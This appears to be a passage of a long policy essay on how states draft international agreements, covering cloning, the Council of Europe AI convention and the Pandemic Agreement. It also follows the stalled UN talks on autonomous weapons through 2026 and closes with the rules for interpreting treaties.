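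States might also be promising only what they would have done anyway. If the state that wants 5 would have imposed a limit of 5 at home regardless, signing a treaty at 5 doesn't change what it does. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised this problem in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had observed that states obey most treaties most of the time, and had concluded that punishment matters little. Downs and colleagues replied that states may obey because the treaties require so little of them. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States gain little by cheating on a shallow agreement, but the gain grows with depth, so a deep agreement needs heavier punishment to hold.

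### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reasons

States can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reason for it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement. Two legislators can vote for the same law protecting endangered species, one out of a duty to nature and the other because a rare plant might yield a medicine. Similarly, two governments could agree to ban AI systems that copy themselves without permission and leave their reasons out of the treaty, even if one fears losing control of such systems and the other fears foreign cyberattacks.

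This works as long as the different reasons lead to the same rule, which they did not in the UN talks on human cloning. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby who is a genetic copy of another person. Hardly any government wanted to allow that, but governments disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo and destroy it to take stem cells for research or treatment. Governments that opposed cloned babies because the procedure was dangerous for the child had no reason to ban therapeutic cloning, but those that objected to creating and destroying embryos thought it was at least as bad as reproductive cloning.

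Costa Rica, with American support, proposed a UN treaty banning both reproductive cloning and the cloning of human embryos for research. Belgium proposed to ban reproductive cloning and let each party choose whether to ban, suspend or regulate other human cloning. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the negotiations. A year later the two sides gave up on a treaty and turned to a non-binding declaration, which the General Assembly adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Germany voted for it and France voted against.

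The United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". This could mean that states should prohibit all cloning because it is incompatible with dignity, or that they should prohibit only the forms that are. Britain, which had already licensed cloning research, announced that it would continue. Governments ended four years of talks without a binding worldwide ban on reproductive cloning, which nearly all of them opposed.

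Supporters of a total ban had a reason to refuse Belgium's compromise: a treaty that let parties regulate therapeutic cloning would have implied that the practice was acceptable. AI negotiations could deadlock for a similar reason. A government that fears superintelligence might hesitate to sign a treaty that banned only AI help with biological weapons if it thought the treaty would make everything else look permitted.

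### Leaving a word open

European states had already agreed on a cloning ban despite their dispute over embryos. In 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a protocol that bans any attempt to create "a human being" genetically identical to another. The drafters left each state to decide what "human being" means. The Netherlands declared that it understood the term to cover only people who have been born, so Dutch law could permit therapeutic cloning. A state that regards an embryo as a human being could read the same words as a ban on therapeutic cloning too. The protocol took effect in 2001, the year the UN talks began.

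This ambiguity was deliberate, and it worked well because every plausible reading forbids the birth of a cloned baby. The parties disagreed only about how much further the ban went. With a vague AI treaty, there might be nothing that every reading forbids. If states agreed to ban systems that pose "an unacceptable risk of loss of control", a government could decide that none of its own companies' systems posed one, and so comply without doing anything. National laws could later interpret the words even more loosely.

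### Letting each party choose

Drafters can instead acknowledge the disagreement openly by offering states a set of options in the treaty. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states are discussing autonomous weapons by consensus, has separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. A state can join by accepting any two protocols. A state can also write its own exception, called a reservation, as Bolivia did to protect the chewing of coca leaf. In general, a reservation must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, though states can argue for years about whether one does. Options at least let drafters decide the exceptions in advance.

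The Council of Europe relied on options in its framework convention on AI. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from interviews with people involved. The European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations. Both preferred a loose text that many states would sign to a strict one with few parties, but they disagreed about whether it should cover private companies. American officials said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for government use of AI. Congress was still debating how to regulate companies, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the United States. The EU wanted the convention to cover companies by default, with a right for parties to exempt them. Civil society groups argued that most of the risks come from the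 private sector.

Article 3 of the Council of Europe (2024) convention sets out the compromise. Every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It must also declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles to them or by "taking other appropriate measures". A party may change its declaration at any time, so a government can move from the stricter option to the looser one without leaving the convention.

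Hoxtell calls this arrangement an opt-in, while Javadi's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* calls it an opt-out. Both names are slightly misleading, because parties don't have to apply the principles to private companies but can't ignore those companies altogether. The declarations so far differ. Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures", according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

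The two sides swapped positions on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, partly because a country such as China would then have to accept limits on its security services in order to join. The EU's member states had just insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention. The Americans gave way. Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to activities related to "the protection of its national security interests", although those activities should still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* calls the formula "particularly elastic", since a state could count almost anything as a national security interest, even tariffs on steel.

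Another exemption caused less argument but matters more for a capability limit. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Civil society groups had asked for obligations from the design stage, but officials feared that these would stifle innovation. A company could therefore train a model of any ability under the convention, as long as it did not release the model or run such tests.

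Despite this flexibility, the convention has been slow to take effect. The drafters allowed only one reservation, for federal states, because the text already contained most of the exceptions parties wanted. They also set a low threshold of five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states. ICT4Peace expected the convention to be in force by early 2025. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU does not count as a member state, so at least four more signatories, three of them member states, must ratify for the convention to take effect.

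*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, summarises the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation for the delay in ratifying. Governments get credit for supporting a binding AI treaty as soon as they sign. Ratifying would bring more work at home and set up a conference of the parties, which would monitor how they apply the convention and could gradually narrow their freedom to regulate. Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law". Signing still has some legal effect, because a signatory must not act to defeat a treaty's purpose while it considers ratification.

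The EU had an easier choice because it had already passed the AI Act. According to Hoxtell, EU officials knew during the talks that complying with the Act would satisfy the convention, and this guided their whole position. The only party to ratify so far is therefore the one that has to change its conduct least, much as Downs and colleagues would have predicted.

### Settling the details later

States that disagree about what to ban can first sign a framework convention, which sets broad aims and leaves the disputed details to later protocols. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas consider whether a global convention of this kind could work for AI. They think it might keep American allies and a Chinese-led group of developing countries from writing separate treaties, since both could agree to broad aims on safety and on sharing AI's benefits. It would also let states write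 detailed rules when they know more about the technology. A detailed treaty rushed through now could lock in bad rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are so hard to amend.

Protocols have often taken a long time, however. The dates below are when each agreement took effect.

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer (1988) | Montreal Protocol (1989) | about 4 months |
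| Biological diversity (1993) | Cartagena Protocol (2003) | 10 years |
| Biological diversity (1993) | Nagoya Protocol (2014) | 21 years |
| Climate change (1994) | Kyoto Protocol (2005) | 11 years |
| Climate change (1994) | Paris Agreement (2016) | 22 years |

Ozone is the exception that advocates of framework conventions often cite, and conditions there were unusually favourable. Few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and scientists reported the hole over Antarctica just as governments were concluding the convention. Frontier AI also comes from a small number of companies, but it has no safer substitute. Delay would also do more harm with AI. If developers keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, training a model with the same ability would take about 240 times less compute after five years. By then a protocol might have to control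 many more developers than negotiators had in mind.

The Pandemic Agreement shows that states can adopt a treaty while postponing its central bargain. World Health Organization (WHO) members adopted it in May 2025, after more than three years of talks that followed the Covid-19 crisis. In committee, 124 states voted in favour, none voted against, and 11 abstained, including Russia, Iran, Italy and Poland. The full assembly adopted the text by consensus the next day, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The United States, which was leaving the WHO, took no part. The text, as quoted by MyJoyOnline, includes a reassurance to governments that WHO staff gain no authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws.

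The negotiators of the pandemic agreement left an exchange to be settled in an annex. Countries where a dangerous virus appears would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return would get a share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. Under a World Health Assembly (2025) resolution, the agreement opens for signature only after the assembly adopts this annex. Governments meant to finish it by May 2026 and missed the date. They held nine negotiating meetings between July 2025 and November 2026, and now aim for May 2027, with three more rounds planned, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Even if they meet the new date, no state will have been able to sign the agreement in the two years after the vote.

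The negotiators also still disagree about what the annex should cover. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that the September draft defined a "pathogen with pandemic potential" as one that could spread continuously among humans and cause a pandemic emergency. Delegates had not yet decided whether to add a list of pathogens and whether to exclude influenza. Drafters of an AI treaty would face much the same questions in defining a "dangerous capability". They would also have to negotiate a similar exchange if developing countries asked for access to advanced AI in return for accepting limits.

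Linking signature to the annex has the advantage that poorer countries do not bind themselves to an agreement whose benefits richer countries can then refuse to specify. If the WHO's members had opened the agreement for signature at once, they might now have a treaty in force without an agreed exchange.

Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid to avoid both outcomes. States would write detailed duties, with verification, on matters where they already agree, and leave the rest to protocols. The convention would list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and would make access to markets or to AI's benefits depend on compliance. If parties could not agree on full verification, they could at least set up a basic system that the conference of the parties could develop without a new protocol.

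These suggestions seem sensible, but they are optimistic about what states already agree on. Villalobos and Maas think the convention could immediately ban the development of some highly advanced systems, such as those able to plan over long periods or those at risk of acting against their makers' intentions. As evidence of common ground, they cite 2024 UN resolutions on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and a growing view among governments and experts that states should prohibit some types or uses of AI. But the resolutions don't ban any systems, so a state that opposes all limits can consistently vote for them.

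### Starting with a few states

A strict treaty among a few states may be worth more than one that is open to everyone but requires little. Javadi prefers a binding UN treaty with fewer parties to a weak one that suits the great powers, and hopes that others will join over time. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made a theoretical case for this approach in 1998. If the states most willing to cooperate set the rules and admit others later, they can achieve deeper cooperation than if everyone negotiates from the start, because latecomers have to accept terms that they would have weakened.

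Past treaties suggest that it matters a great deal which states start. In 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a complete ban, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Baker gives a more encouraging example. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the largest chemical arsenals, agreed to destroy most of them and to work towards a worldwide ban. Their agreement never took effect, but the Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993, and almost every state has joined it. MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence follows this second pattern, with the United States and China in charge at first. In the example of the five states, that would mean starting with the states that want 0 and 2, which will not agree on anything strict unless something changes their minds.

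A treaty written by powerful states to suit themselves can alienate other states. Baker notes that an accident with advanced AI would probably not stay within the borders of the countries that built it, so other states have a strong claim to help set the rules. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime has 76 parties, according to ICT4Peace, but China, Russia and India stayed out, and Brazil joined only in 2022. States that had not helped draft it resented being asked to accept it, and the UN eventually negotiated a separate cybercrime treaty. The Council's AI convention may have the same problem. Once it is in force, a state that took no part in drafting it can join only by invitation, and every party must consent. Baker proposes that the founding states commit to a global regime from the outset and admit any state that accepts the controls.

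### Is a shared goal enough to start?

Some advocates of an AI treaty think it is too early to worry about drafting, because governments that want the same outcome can work out the rules as they negotiate. In trade talks, governments start out wanting more trade and learn what the other side will give up only by bargaining. Governments also wanted to avoid nuclear war long before they agreed how, and over the decades they concluded separate treaties on testing, the spread of weapons and the size of arsenals. On this view, the Pandemic Agreement is weak because its supporters never agreed on its purpose. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, while others wanted better supply chains or stronger health systems. An AI treaty could have the single purpose of preventing anyone from building superintelligence until there is good reason to think it safe.

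Critics argue that vague goals produce empty treaties. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov has described "empty institutions", such as the UN Forum on Forests, which governments set up without any real powers and which then reduce the pressure on governments to act. Villalobos and Maas take this risk seriously, and also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states resort to a framework convention when they are already deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too. Some governments will treat a vague treaty's minimum requirements as all they have to do.

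Nuclear history gives optimists about an AI treaty less support than they claim. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to rid the world of atomic weapons. The Americans wanted international control first and disarmament afterwards, the Soviets wanted the reverse, and neither plan was adopted. Their first treaty to limit nuclear testing came in 1963, by which time they had more than 30,000 warheads between them. The delay did not end in catastrophe because nobody used the weapons. People who fear superintelligence think that building it could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If they are right, a similar delay would defeat the purpose of a treaty.

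Still, states lose little by starting talks, and the advocates are right that a government's opening position is a poor guide to what it would accept in exchange for something else. The numbers in the example were fixed, but real ones can change. A shared goal helps most when it is precise enough to rule something out, as the American-Chinese agreement on nuclear launch decisions is. States do not yet share even a goal on superintelligence. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union at least said they wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, whereas the American government in 2026 does not accept that AI needs an international limit.

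## Why have states not agreed on rules for autonomous weapons?

In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and the talks have gone on ever since. Almost every government says that people must stay responsible for what such weapons do, but there is still no treaty. The main reason is that the CCW works by consensus, and Russia, the United States and Israel oppose binding rules. Disputes over definitions also took up years. Even after settling much of that disagreement in September 2026, the parties could not agree in November to negotiate a treaty.

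### Thirteen years of mandates

Diplomats held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite the name, its members are mostly diplomats and government lawyers, and any party can attend. Its instructions have changed slowly. In 2021 the parties told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Diplomats use "instrument" for any agreed document, from a treaty to a non-binding declaration, so the group could draft rules for three years without deciding whether they would be binding.

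Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, merged the states' proposals into a single draft and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, said the draft was good enough to negotiate from, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of them were among the CCW's 128 parties, enough to start treaty talks if the CCW decided by majority.

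### Control or judgement?

Campaigners have argued since 2013 for "meaningful human control" over attacks. The phrase has no agreed definition, but it usually means that someone should understand what a weapon is about to do and be able to stop it. The United States prefers a phrase from its own military policy, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Suppose a commander studies a valley, learns how a group of drones behaves, and sends them to destroy any tanks they find there over the next three hours. The commander has used judgement, but if the drones lose radio contact, it is doubtful that anyone controls them. A rule requiring human judgement would therefore allow more weapons than a rule requiring human control, and the word "appropriate" lets each state decide how much judgement is enough.

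In den Bosch's draft combined the two ideas and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At an online meeting of the group in May 2025, the United States objected to treating that phrase as one standard (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), explained what the phrase would require. Commanders would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The system could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and someone would have to be able to deactivate it in time, or it would have to disable itself. The commander in the example would have met some of these conditions by limiting the system to one valley, one kind of target and three hours.

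### What to ban and what to regulate

Many states want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, but they disagree about which to ban. Germany's foreign ministry would ban weapons that are completely beyond human command, according to Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, would ban any autonomous weapon that targets people or has unpredictable effects.

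China proposed a much narrower ban in a 2022 working paper. It would count a weapon as unacceptable only if the weapon is lethal, acts without any human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and keeps learning in ways people do not expect. An army has little use for a weapon that it cannot switch off and that may attack its own soldiers. China could therefore support this ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to want, which may explain why it is open to a treaty while building autonomous weapons.

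The December draft did not require much more. It prohibited the use of weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, which that law already forbids. The ICRC wanted any treaty to go further. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces and armed groups might also acquire these weapons.

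The ICRC would also limit targets to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Other objects, such as a civilian bus carrying troops, can become lawful targets for a time because of how an army uses them. A weapon that determines when to strike might hit the bus after it has gone back to carrying civilians. Earlier versions of the draft contained this restriction, but the chair's summer 2026 version did not.

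### The definition that states agreed

States also disputed which weapons the rules should cover. The December draft described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. In 2025, some delegations worried that requiring all three could let a system escape the rules if a person or a separate program did the identifying. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Austria warned that adopting a poor definition to reach consensus could damage the talks "for decades or even centuries". The United States replied that the group could achieve both quality and consensus.

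In the last hours of the September 2026 session, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding of its final definition, and the United Nations published a transcript. Under that understanding, the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had rejected proposals based on a weapon's primary function or the purpose engineers designed it for, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the rules by calling a self-targeting drone a surveillance tool.

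The definition excludes weapons that attack a target, or a specific group of targets, that people have already chosen. A missile that steers itself to a column of tanks soldiers have spotted is therefore excluded, whereas a drone that they send to look for tanks and that decides which ones to hit is covered. The chair's explanation partly responded to some delegations that had feared an exception for such "fire-and-forget" missiles would make the definition too narrow.

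This is a definition by capability, which a limit on AI models would also need. States took more than a decade to reach it, for a class of machines far easier to describe than superintelligence. They may have agreed only because the text is not binding. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, did not require constant direct human control and should not become a step towards a treaty. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and that doubt seems fair.

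### What the September text lost

The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. The text says that control and human judgement are necessary for complying with the law of war, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. It also has sections on reducing risks and on accountability. But several provisions from earlier drafts did not survive:

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted text |
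|---|---|---|
| Weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | States refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring them | No such paragraph |
| Design and development | Rules apply at these stages | No reference |
| Predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable operation | Required | No reference |
| Ethical considerations | Commanders give them due regard | No reference |
| Targets identified by AI | A person reviews certain targets before an attack | No such rule |
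| Law covered | All international law | Law of war only |

In den Bosch dropped the paragraph on making and transferring weapons, as he explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. He left the subject for possible future negotiations.

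The United States and Russia are responsible for most of the other deletions. Their diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, and each country had about ten legal experts, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. Most other delegations had far fewer lawyers. The UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave.

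A change of word order may matter too. The earlier drafts asked for "human judgement and control", but the American and Turkish delegates both described the agreed text as dealing with "control and human judgment". In the second phrase, "human" clearly applies only to "judgment", so a government could argue that software may exercise the control if a person exercised judgement beforehand.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

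The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the one from 16 to 21 November 2026 had to decide what to do with the September text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to launch negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. The United States instead proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, as WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its procedural objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled.

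Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the closed sessions. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so the commentary is partisan, but the sequence of drafts is specific:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
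| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

A clear majority backed the first version. Løvold blames the United States and Russia jointly for Thursday's alternatives, and for a sentence that would have made the new document mainly clarify or codify existing law. The "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is already a framework convention with five protocols on particular weapons. On Friday night, the states that wanted a treaty gave up the word "protocol" in stages, hoping to win over both powers. Russia then objected to "negotiate"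 and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind.

The wording of the mandate mattered because a protocol binds the states that join it, while an instrument may bind nobody. Agreeing to negotiate prohibitions would also have meant accepting that some autonomous weapons should be banned beyond what existing law prohibits, which Russia denies. Russia still accepted some form of mandate, perhaps to keep the subject in a forum where it has a veto.

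The United States also asked for the group to have five years, but it got two. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told The Guardian the Russians had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans looked for a text that everyone could accept. Løvold gives that difference less weight, and the result was the same for the states that wanted a treaty.

The group must now develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the path to a binding agreement is "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That is true, but any one party can block such an agreement in 2028. The 2021 mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Five years later, the states have added a deadline and the word "instrument".

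### Reasons for and against binding rules

At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia argued that the law of war already applies in full to weapons that use AI. It sees no convincing reason to add preventive restrictions. It accepts that people should control such weapons but thinks each state should decide how. It also argues that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful, though it gave no evidence for this at the meeting.

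At that meeting, the United States wanted more time for experts to work out how existing law applies to these weapons, possibly in specialist subgroups, and for states to share their practices voluntarily. Its delegate did not reject a treaty outright. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*), the United States and Russia favour national guidelines over binding international rules. Both are also developing these weapons and do not want to fall behind. India added that states face different security conditions and that rules should not stigmatise new technology.

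Supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies, but they object that it leaves too much to each government. Austria told the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. Two armies could review the same drone, reach opposite conclusions about whether it can tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one, and both claim to have complied with the law. A specific rule, such as the ban on targeting people, would remove much of that discretion.

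Russia's argument that autonomous weapons could reduce harm is strongest for targets such as missiles and warships, where few civilians are nearby and a machine may react faster than a crew. The ICRC's proposal would still allow those uses but would forbid autonomous attacks on people, where machines are most likely to make mistakes about who is a lawful target. The argument is therefore a reasonable objection to a ban on all autonomous weapons, but a weak one to the ICRC's proposal.

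The positions of the states in the middle are less clear. Antena 3, summarising The Guardian, lists France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among countries that opposed binding law and wanted a non-binding agreement. But WGCU counted France and Germany among at least 50 states that had called for a strict timetable to agree on binding rules. Both reports can be partly right. France said in September that it could accept a mandate for negotiations but would work with anything that had consensus, and the German government took a similar position after the conference. Governments that are willing to accept a weaker agreement usually do so in a forum where any one state can block a decision.

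### National rules and declarations

Without a treaty, each military writes its own rules. The best known is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and that they follow the law of war. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops use them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not ban any category of autonomous weapon.

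In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. By late September it had not released the update, IANS reported. The Washington Post pointed out that some of the directive's requirements resemble those that American diplomats had just removed from the UN text. This suggests that the United States objects less to the content of such rules than to having other governments hold it to them. The directive is internal policy, which a president can change without asking Congress or any ally.

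Governments have also tried non-binding declarations. In Spain in February 2026, 35 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, signed one that set out 20 principles, according to Asia Financial. The United States and China declined to sign. The signers also supported clear chains of command, testing and training, and promised to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security".

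At the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries including the United States endorsed a vaguer "blueprint for action". Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. Tension between the United States and its European allies also made some countries hesitate. The number of supporters fell by nearly half in under two years, which suggests that some states will not endorse a specific text even if it is non-binding.

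### Ways around the veto

Supporters of a treaty have three main alternatives to the current talks. One is to use Article 8 of the CCW, which Panama suggested exploring and Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, also discusses. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider an additional protocol. The 70 parties that support negotiations are a majority, so Russia could not stop the conference from opening. Russia could probably still block any new protocol, because states must adopt one in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980.

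The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and few states object there. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed its December 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. The Assembly's resolution of 1 December 2025, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), affirms that human rights law applies to these weapons, which gives it a wider legal scope than the CCW's September text. In autumn 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. That number overstates support for a treaty, because "instrument" can also mean guidelines, and some of the 163 would be content with those.

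The Arms Trade Treaty shows how states can adopt a treaty through the UN General Assembly when a few of them block it elsewhere. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia never signed, and the United States signed but has not ratified it.

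A group of states can also leave the UN process. In 1996, after a CCW conference had produced only weak limits on landmines, Canada invited willing governments to write a ban, and they signed it 14 months later. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. That treaty took 15 months from the first meeting in February 2007 to the final text in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch cited such speed in November when she rejected the American proposal for five years.

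About 160 states are parties to the landmine treaty. The United States, Russia and China are not, but the United States gradually stopped deploying landmines and cut its stockpile, which suggests that a treaty can influence states outside it. But the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, and Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. In March 2026, In den Bosch mentioned these withdrawals as part of the difficult background to the talks and warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty (Al-Monitor, 2026).

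The landmine ban could supply some of the wording for rules on autonomous weapons. It defines an anti-personnel mine as one that explodes from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people uses almost the same phrase. A mine is a very simple autonomous weapon, since nobody decides whom it kills. Governments that have renounced mines would find it hard to explain why a drone that waits for a person to appear is different.

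Compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to judge than compliance with a ban on landmines, which inspectors can count and destroy. A remotely piloted drone may need only new software to choose its own targets, and it would look the same afterwards. Armies also have a growing reason to make that change, because an enemy can jam the radio link to a pilot, and a drone that chooses its own targets can attack without that link.

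Some supporters of a treaty would not follow a group that left the CCW to negotiate one. South Africa wants negotiations now but warned in September against moving them outside the CCW, and South Korea and India also fear competing sets of rules. The seven states that made the November proposal are the most likely to start a separate treaty. It could set a clear standard on attacking people and on human control, and might in time make other armies more cautious. But states bordering Russia would have to give up weapons that Russia keeps if they joined, and five of them have just decided not to do that with mines.

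## How can national laws change what a treaty means?

Suppose the states that want rules on autonomous weapons concluded a treaty requiring human control over attacks. Each army would still write its own instructions on what counts as control. If most armies decided that one officer approving a mission in the morning was enough, the treaty could come to mean that without any change to its text. International law allows some of this, because parties may clarify a treaty by the way they apply it, but it can be hard to tell at the time whether they are clarifying a duty or narrowing it.

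### The rules for reading a treaty

The rules for interpreting treaties come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States never ratified it, but governments and courts generally accept its rules on interpretation as customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the convention. Under Article 31, a reader starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in good faith, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. If a treaty banned training "very large" AI models, for example, those words would not give a number, but an annex listing compute figures would be part of the context and might supply one. The treaty's purpose would at least rule out a threshold so high that nobody could ever build a model that reached it.

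Article 31 also requires readers to take account of any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and any later practice in applying the treaty that "establishes the agreement of the parties" on that meaning. If the meaning is still obscure or leads to an absurd result, Article 32 lets readers use other evidence, mainly the drafts and minutes of the negotiations.

The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) sets out how states' later practice in applying a treaty can affect its interpretation. It contains the conclusions of a study that the International Law Commission, a group of lawyers that works for the UN, finished in 2018. Conduct by any branch of government can count as practice, including passing a law or deciding a court case, but what companies do does not count by itself. Practice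 carries more weight if it is clear, specific and repeated. Even one party's conduct may serve as supplementary evidence under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. For practice to have the greater weight that Article 31 gives, the parties must share an understanding of the treaty that they know of and accept. They need not all act on it, because silence can amount to acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction".

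A national law both carries out a treaty and serves as evidence of what the treaty means. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. But a government that passes a permissive law usually argues that the treaty already allowed what the law permits.

The Commission's conclusions limit how far practice can change a treaty. The Commission presumes that parties who agree on a practice intend to interpret their treaty, not amend it, and notes that states have not generally recognised a power to amend a treaty through practice alone. The limit is not strict, though. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's five permanent members for most decisions, so on a plain reading an abstention by one of them would block a resolution. The Council has nevertheless passed resolutions despite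 such abstentions since the 1940s, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, accepted that practice in 1971.

### Who decides

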